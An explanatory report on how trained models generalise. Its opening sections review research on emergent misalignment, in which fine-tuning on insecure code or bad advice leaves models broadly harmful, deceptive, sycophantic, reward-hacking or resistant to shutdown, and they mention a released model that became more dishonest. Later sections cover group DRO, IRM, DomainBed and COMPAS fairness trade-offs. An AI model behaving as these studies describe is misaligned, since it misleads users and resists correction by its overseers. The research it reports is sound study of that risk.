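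Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% rate for GPT-4o came from eight chosen questions, and that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues add that rates depend on the questions, the judging model and the score that counts as misaligned. When they measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they found that models with nearly the same overall rate could behave badly in quite different ways.

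Emergent misalignment is a case of underspecification. The 6,000 examples fit both the rule "write insecure code when asked for code" and the rule "harm the user", so they don't determine which one the model learns.

### Outdated bird names

Harmless behaviour can spread too. Betley, Cocola and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on outdated bird names made it answer as if it were the nineteenth century (described in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026).

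The bird names suggest an explanation for both results. In the model's original training text, old bird names appear mostly in old books, so a text that uses them is probably old in other respects too. Suppose the odds that a text comes from a nineteenth-century author start at 1 to 1,000, and that such an author is ten times as likely as a modern one to use each old name. After three independent names, the odds are even. After six, they are 1,000 to 1, and the best prediction for the next word is whatever a nineteenth-century author would write, on any subject.

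The same calculation fits the insecure code. A malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to answer an innocent request with flawed code, so each example raises the odds that the author is malicious. If the user has asked for flawed code to show a class, a helpful programmer would provide it too, so the odds don't change.

Fine-tuning doesn't calculate these odds, but it could have a similar effect if the model already has a compact internal representation of who is writing and gradient descent adjusts it.

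### The persona explanation

Nadaf looked for such a representation before any harmful training took place. Each layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called activations. In the 14-billion-parameter model Nadaf used, the list has 5,120 numbers.

Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. For each of four unrelated subjects, Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions in the space of activations. The directions from different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

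Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these persona directions from its activations. In a separate test, Nadaf added the directions to the model without fine-tuning it.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added strongly | 45.4% |

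These results are good evidence that the directions existed before the fine-tuning and that misalignment can depend on them. It is less clear what removing them took away from the model. The model also stopped giving bad advice in the subject it was being trained on, and its score for this behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have left the model unable to portray any bad character. Removing the directions only after training, when the model was already misaligned, eliminated about a third of the misaligned answers.

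The study also failed to reproduce the comparison with teaching material. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the same code with an educational purpose. A more sensitive measurement of the first training step showed the expected difference, but it was small. All these results come from a single model.

Some later evidence fits the persona view. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learned a behaviour while an instruction assigned it a character, such as a "competitor". Normally the behaviour stayed largely confined to that character. But when earlier training had brought the character closer to the model's default one, the behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. For reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task to get a high score), the measure of how confined the behaviour was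 to the character fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even if developers never trained it to be a safe assistant. Betley and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned a model that had learned only to predict text. The misalignment therefore doesn't require fine-tuning to reverse a persona that developers created through safety training. The model answered every question with code, so the team had to place its questions inside a programming task. Harmful answers are hard to tell from insecure code in that setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

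### The similarity explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that harmful behaviour spreads from training examples to similar inputs, as expected from ordinary generalisation.

Researchers measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from the average training prompt, using the activations of the model before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and had another model score how evil the answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and score. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, in the layer where the relationship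 was strongest.

Li and colleagues have three further arguments:

- **Format matters.** When they rewrote the training examples in another format, for example by turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, although the content was the same.
- **The directions differ between datasets.** In one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with its own misalignment cut the rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%.
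- **A deliberately evil persona behaves differently.** When an instruction told the models to be evil, their answers were bad whether or not a prompt resembled the training data. The average correlation was −0.08, though it varied widely between models.

The similarity account is better at explaining where misalignment appears than why it appears at all. Betley and colleagues paired the same requests with secure code and with insecure code, so any new question is equally far from both sets of requests. Only the insecure code made the models misaligned. The training answers must therefore determine what spreads, while similarity between prompts helps determine how far it spreads. A persona could spread unevenly in this way, and in Nadaf's model the rate of misaligned answers ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others.

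The two accounts conflict over whether all the datasets act on one shared structure. Nadaf found that models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had moved in almost the same direction. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between models trained on advice, but little or none between those and models trained on code. Domingues and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the cause remains contested because each explanation is based on a different mix of models, data and training methods.

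### How far the effect is predictable

If emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, researchers should be able to predict it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly from the activations each question produced before fine-tuning. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the answers' scores. The method needs some scored answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't replace the training run. They also found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on chemistry answers people had written on a public forum. The answers with the most negative votes had a larger effect, but even the highest-rated answers had some effect.

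In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a pattern like the one Miller and colleagues reported for image classifiers. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, then compared the rate of unsafe answers on that subject with the rate on others. On suitably scaled axes, the points for different models lay close to a single line for each pair of subjects. A line fitted to four models explained a median of 67% of the variation in the fifth. For sycophancy, the figure was 94%. Researchers can thus use a new model's rate of unsafe medical advice to estimate its rate of unsafe advice about home repairs, but they must train the model before they can measure the first rate.

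Predicting the outcome from the data alone is harder. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault. Leading language models, when simply asked, scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on the ranking measure used in the sepsis study, on which guessing scores 0.5. A system built for the task scored 0.80. It combined a language model's reading of the dataset with facts such as how often the fault had appeared after other training runs. The study measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match its behaviour in conversation.

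People aren't good at predicting what behaviour a dataset will cause either. Ye and colleagues showed 21 machine-learning researchers small datasets that looked ordinary but had caused unrelated behaviour, such as distress or resistance to being shut down. In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset had caused, where guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. The test was deliberately hard, since most of the datasets came from a search for surprising effects.

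Such effects occur in products. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that data meant to teach the model business skills had made it more dishonest.

### Mathematics and the claim that models only recombine

*Desired behaviors* notes that many critics have focused on the limits of learning from the statistics of text. A popular version of this criticism is that language models can only recombine their examples.

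The criticism that language models only recombine what is in their training text is literally true but rules out very little. Most steps in most new proofs are familiar. If a proof has 30 steps and there are 50 familiar moves to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁵¹ possible sequences. Nearly all are worthless, and the achievement is finding one that works. The criticism is significant only if it means that models can't find valuable combinations that their examples don't already contain.

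Results from 2026 refute that version. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture that month, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model can't have copied the answer from its training text, because the problem had been open for 80 years.

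By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

In other cases, "recombination" is a fair description. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 (*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, Quanta Magazine, November 2026).

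It doesn't follow that next-word prediction alone can produce new mathematics. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can often check an answer, and rewarding correct answers can strengthen methods that no example contains. It also suits search, in which a model makes many attempts and keeps those that pass a check. Each makes the other more effective. If a model finds a certain proof once in a million attempts, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts finds it is about 0.02%. If training raises the success rate to 2% per attempt, that chance rises to about 98%.

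Neither works without a model that already makes promising attempts. With 10⁵¹ sequences to choose from, random moves would almost never earn a reward, and Tao made the same point about a real case in his remark about brute force. A model learns to make promising attempts largely by predicting human mathematical writing.

The published proofs don't show how much each stage contributed. Finding out would require giving the same problem to the same model before and after reinforcement learning, each time with one attempt and with thousands. Without that comparison, the results show only what the whole system can do, and supervised learning is just one part of it. The results are also weak evidence of what the system can do in subjects where answers are hard to check. A program can test a counterexample in algebra, but no similar test can establish whether a model has judged a job applicant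 fairly.

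## What corrections can change, and what they cost

If the best-fitting rule repeats a prejudice or relies on a shortcut, more training on the same examples won't fix it, so a correction has to add something the examples lacked.

| What the developer adds | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New or better-chosen examples | More X-rays from patients whom a model serves badly | Access to the right cases |
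| A different label | Chronic conditions instead of health costs | A record closer to what one wants to predict |
| Weights on examples | Counting each old patient's record five times | Knowledge of how the new cases differ |
| Group membership | Training that concentrates on the worst-served group | A group label for every training example |
| Several training environments | Photographs from different countries | A record of where each example came from, and a guess about what stays the same |
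| A constraint on the outcome | Equal error rates for two groups | A decision about which kind of equality matters |

Collecting new examples is often the simplest remedy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of them, rather than rely on a system trained on photographs. More elaborate methods matter when such examples are unavailable.

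### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over rules f: the largest R̂_g(f) among all groups g

Here R̂_g(f) is the average loss on the training examples from group g.

Suppose again that 90% of cases belong to a group in which the share of 1s is 0.8, and 10% to a group in which it is 0.3, and that the rule must predict one number for everyone. Plain training gives a prediction of 0.75, with a squared loss of 0.16 for the large group and 0.41 for the small one. Group DRO gives 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 for both groups. The sizes of the groups no longer affect the prediction, but the average loss over all cases rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

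The program keeps a weight for each group. At every step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, then adjusts the parameters using the new weights.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets. They made the first, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" can serve as a shortcut. The team compared group DRO with plain training and with upweighting, which shows the network each group equally often.

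| Dataset | Plain training: average / worst group | Upweighting: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO gave up 3.5 points of average accuracy and gained almost 28 points for the worst group.

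These gains depended on strong regularisation. With ordinary settings, the networks fitted essentially every training example, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had little to improve. On CelebA, its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as for plain training. For Waterbirds, raising the penalty on large parameters to 10,000 times its usual value prevented the network from fitting every example. Plain training then fitted the rare group poorly, and test accuracy on that group fell to 21.3%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. Adding an allowance for small groups, which tend to have larger generalisation gaps, raised group DRO's accuracy to 90.5%.

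Group DRO also works only if someone has noticed the shortcut and recorded it for each training example. A hospital that had never thought about surgical ink could not have used group DRO to correct the melanoma classifier. Later research has tried to relax this requirement. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) compares methods that need group labels for all the training data, only for validation, or not at all. Waterbirds is still a standard test and group DRO a standard baseline, for instance in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

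### Why the effect of weights can vanish

A rule with few parameters has to make some errors, and weighting the training examples influences where it makes them. This trade-off doesn't arise for a large network that can fit every example.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made errors on one class count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, this weighting strongly affected how many test pictures the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave about the same result as no weighting. The effect also faded in a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

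A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the courier's rule has three parameters, for city kilometres, motorway kilometres and parcels, and there are two records:

- One city kilometre and one parcel took 5 minutes.
- One motorway kilometre and one parcel took 4 minutes.

All three parameters start at zero. At each step, the city record changes the city and parcel parameters by equal amounts, and the motorway record changes the motorway and parcel parameters by equal amounts. The parameters therefore always have the form (a, b, a + b). Fitting both records requires 2a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 4, so a = 2 and b = 1. As long as the steps are small enough for training to settle, counting the motorway record a hundred times instead of once changes the values the parameters take during training, but they still end at (2, 1, 3).

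Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this for linear rules with more parameters than examples, provided that training reaches zero error and the examples' inputs are linearly independent. For neural networks, they prove that the difference between weighted and plain training shrinks towards zero as the width grows. Their results also cover group DRO, because they allow the examples' weights to change during training. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower accuracy on the training examples substantially, which fits what Sagawa and colleagues found.

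These proofs use squared loss. With log loss, the parameters of a linear rule that separates the classes keep growing during training, but the boundary between the classes approaches the one with the widest margin on either side. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on the weight each one is given. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes how weights act in this setting.

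Developers can keep some of the importance weights' effect by stopping training early. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) provides a theoretical model of this practice. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters also restored some of the effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. The weights' effect then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, and it is unclear how to choose that strength. Importance weights can still be used to estimate a finished rule's error on a new mix of patients, because that calculation doesn't involve training.

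### Invariant risk minimisation

When data come from several sources, differences between the sources can help identify a shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of photographs of cows and camels from two countries. In one country, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the other 90% do. The link between cows and grass varies, but the animal's shape identifies a cow in both countries. Practitioners usually shuffle the photographs together, which removes this clue.

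Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a way of describing the input, Φ, for which one final classifier w is the best choice in every environment:

minimise the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over environments e, where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in each of them

That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version uses a penalty. It multiplies all the rule's scores by a number w and measures how each environment's loss would change if w moved slightly away from 1. If making every score a little more or less confident would reduce the loss in some environment, the rule isn't the best one there. The quantity to minimise is the sum over environments of

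R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²

where λ controls the strength of the penalty.

The team tested IRM by training networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. They flipped 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape could predict its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Colour was the better predictor during training, but its link to the label differed between the two training environments, while the link between shape and label did not.

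| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Plain training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM lowered accuracy by nearly 17 points in the training environments and raised it by almost 50 in the new one. Removing the colour worked better, but that required knowing that colour was the problem.

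### DomainBed

A year later, two members of the IRM team, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, released DomainBed, a set of tools for comparing such methods on equal terms. They tested nine methods on seven image datasets, each with several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each test left one environment out of training. They gave every method the same types of network and the same number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

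Plain training averaged 67.0% in the unseen environments, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. The best method reached 67.2%. On the coloured digits, averaged over every choice of held-out environment, plain training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%.

These figures come from tuning each method on held-out examples from the training environments. When the researchers instead tuned with labelled examples from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% on the coloured digits and plain training 58.5%. A developer who doesn't know where a system will be used has no such examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings.

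Later work has mostly agreed with the DomainBed finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes similar results on the WILDS collection of real-world shifts, and notes that adding unlabelled data from the new environment often failed to improve on plain training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* gives the DomainBed finding as its reason for comparing methods that combine several kinds of input.

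IRM's guarantee for linear rules can require more environments as the number of inputs grows, and Arjovsky and colleagues had no comparable proof for neural networks. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of the practical version of IRM on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature.

The comparison may also overstate how well plain training copes with shifts. Salaudeen and colleagues have argued that the shifts in many benchmarks leave the shortcuts intact, so a rule that relies on them loses no accuracy. Such a rule fails on the coloured digits, where the shift reverses the shortcut. The DomainBed result is good evidence that none of the tested methods reliably improved on plain training in general, but it doesn't show that plain training is safe.

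### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns the reverse, the probability of the input given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(label | input) is proportional to P(input | label) × P(label)

To classify a text, the program puts each possible label in front of it and checks which label makes the text most probable. For images, it adds noise and checks which label helps a model remove the noise most accurately.

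Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that once an ordinary network can label most examples from the background, its loss on them is nearly flat, so training does little to make it learn about the bird. A generative model has to account for the whole picture, including the bird. They tested the idea on five datasets, without giving any method information about the shortcuts.

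| Dataset | Plain training: familiar cases / hard cases | Generative classifier: familiar cases / hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| Satellite images from later years | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| Toxic online comments | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

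"Hard cases" means the worst group, the new hospital, or the worst region in later years. The 79.4% on Waterbirds is not comparable with group DRO's 91.4%, because all these networks started from random parameters, while Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained ones.

The improvement on hard cases appeared in all five datasets, but on the online comments it came with a drop of almost 11 points in ordinary accuracy. Using the classifiers also takes a great deal of computation, because the program has to test every label separately, and many times each for images. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation currently needed for image models impractically high.

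The researchers' analysis of a simplified problem suggests when the generative method helps. A linear version relied more on features that varied little among cases with the same label. When the genuine feature was very consistent, this version ignored a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the researchers made the genuine feature noisier, it did worse than the ordinary method on both familiar and hard cases. The generative method would probably not help with the coloured digits, because colour was the more consistent clue during training.

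### When an unstable feature is worth using

IRM and group DRO are designed to stop a rule from relying on features whose link to the label may change. But such a feature can carry information found nowhere else in the record. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose deciding for each new environment whether to use it.

A simplified version of their main example shows the difficulty. Suppose a patient's recovery time is the sum of an age effect, the severity of the disease and random noise. Nobody records severity, but a laboratory reading equals severity plus separate noise. The age effect, severity and the two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The best rule adds the age effect to half of the reading's deviation from its average. The table compares this rule with one that uses only age, in the original hospital and in two others.

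| Hospital | Variance of the reading | Squared error with the reading | Squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Less precise laboratory | 6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| More varied patients | 6 | 2.5 | 6 |

The reading is useful in the original hospital and harmful where the laboratory is less precise. A developer could notice the higher variance there without knowing any recovery times, and drop the reading. But in a hospital where severity itself varies more, the variance of the reading rises by the same amount, and dropping it would more than double the error. If all the quantities follow bell curves, the inputs in these last two hospitals have identical distributions, so no method that uses only unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both, and someone has to know or find out what changed.

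The method can learn when to drop the feature if the training environments include shifts that disrupt it in recognisable ways. Zuo and Wang tested this on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment. Their method had an average squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary linear regression. A strict method that accepts only inputs with a stable relationship to the outcome rejected every weather variable and had an error of 47.4. The most accurate method let every coefficient vary with the day's weather and had an error of 30.4. On census incomes, where each state was an environment, Zuo and Wang's method improved on ordinary regression by less than half a percent.

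### Four fairness measures that cannot all be equal

A fairness constraint adds a requirement that comes from people's values rather than from data. When pymetrics tried to remove group differences from its models, it was making this kind of correction. Any such constraint needs a definition of equal treatment, and some definitions conflict.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that both findings were correct and that one largely followed from the other.

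Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of people who reoffend.
- The precision is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly rates Np × (1 − miss rate) of them high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

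false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ, unless the tool is never wrong about the people it rates high-risk or rates no reoffender high-risk. With a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3, for example:

| In a group of 1,000 | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
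|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 150 of 500 | 90 of 700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the tool's precision and miss rate were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones, which widened the gap.

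### Which criterion should give way

Northpointe held that precision should be equal in both groups. Flores and colleagues, who also criticised ProPublica, defended calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they are in. On either view, a rating should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Calibration is an established standard in educational and psychological testing.

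ProPublica judged the tool by its errors. Chouldechova illustrates why these errors matter with a simple policy in which a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by that amount times the difference in false-positive rates. Even if the tool is equally precise for both groups, people in one group who would not reoffend can therefore receive longer sentences on average.

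The example above shows what each choice would cost.

| What differs between the groups | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 | What stays equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 | Precision 0.7, miss rate 0.3 |
| Miss rate | 0.7 | 0.3 | Precision 0.7, false-positive rate 0.13 |
| Precision | 0.7 | 0.5 | False-positive rate 0.30, miss rate 0.3 |

Chouldechova suggests that, at least in some cases, precision should be allowed to differ between groups. In the COMPAS data, equalising the false-positive rates while keeping precision equal would raise the miss rate for Black defendants to about 0.7, a large loss of accuracy. Allowing precision to differ even slightly makes many more combinations of error rates possible. A court could do this by setting a different cut-off for each group, but two defendants with the same score might then receive different ratings because of their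 race.

Another criterion, statistical parity, requires the tool to rate the same share of each group as high-risk. Chouldechova considers it suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

If nobody chooses between calibration and equal error rates, ordinary training still pushes scores towards calibration within each group, as Liu and colleagues proved. Where base rates differ between groups, the error rates then usually differ too, even though nobody decided that they should.

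All of these calculations assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Chouldechova warns that many offenders are never caught, citing figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the measured base rates and error rates are both wrong, and a tool that satisfies a constraint in the recorded data may violate it once uncaught offenders are counted.

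### What testing can add

Testing can show whether a correction worked and where people shouldn't rely on the corrected rule, though it doesn't correct the rule itself. The simplest step is to report accuracy by group. Plain training on Waterbirds looked excellent, with 97% overall accuracy, until Sagawa and colleagues measured each group separately. Such a report requires group labels only for the test examples, but the test set must include enough examples from each group.

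Developers can stress-test a model for a suspected shortcut by cropping the ink out of a photograph or putting a waterbird against a land background. They can also train without any data from one hospital or country and then test on it, as DomainBed does, which is more realistic than testing on a random sample from familiar sources. Both tests cover only the changes someone thought to include.

Once a system is in use, its operators can compare new inputs with the training data, but Zuo and Wang's example shows that the inputs alone may not reveal whether the rule still works. Checking a sample of new cases against their true labels is more reliable. About 100 cases would usually be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 7.5% to 17.5%, as in the clinic with more old patients. A bank may have to wait years to learn the true labels.

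A system can also decline to predict and pass the case to a person. With the rewards from the earlier example (1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining), answering is worthwhile only if the system is more than 80% likely to be right. This works only if the system estimates that probability accurately, and a distribution shift can make the estimate wrong too.

Whether declining to answer helps also depends on who decides instead. In the toy hiring record, every score is 0.6 or 0.4, so a system with this threshold would decline every case and send all 2,000 applicants back to the managers whose decisions created the gap.
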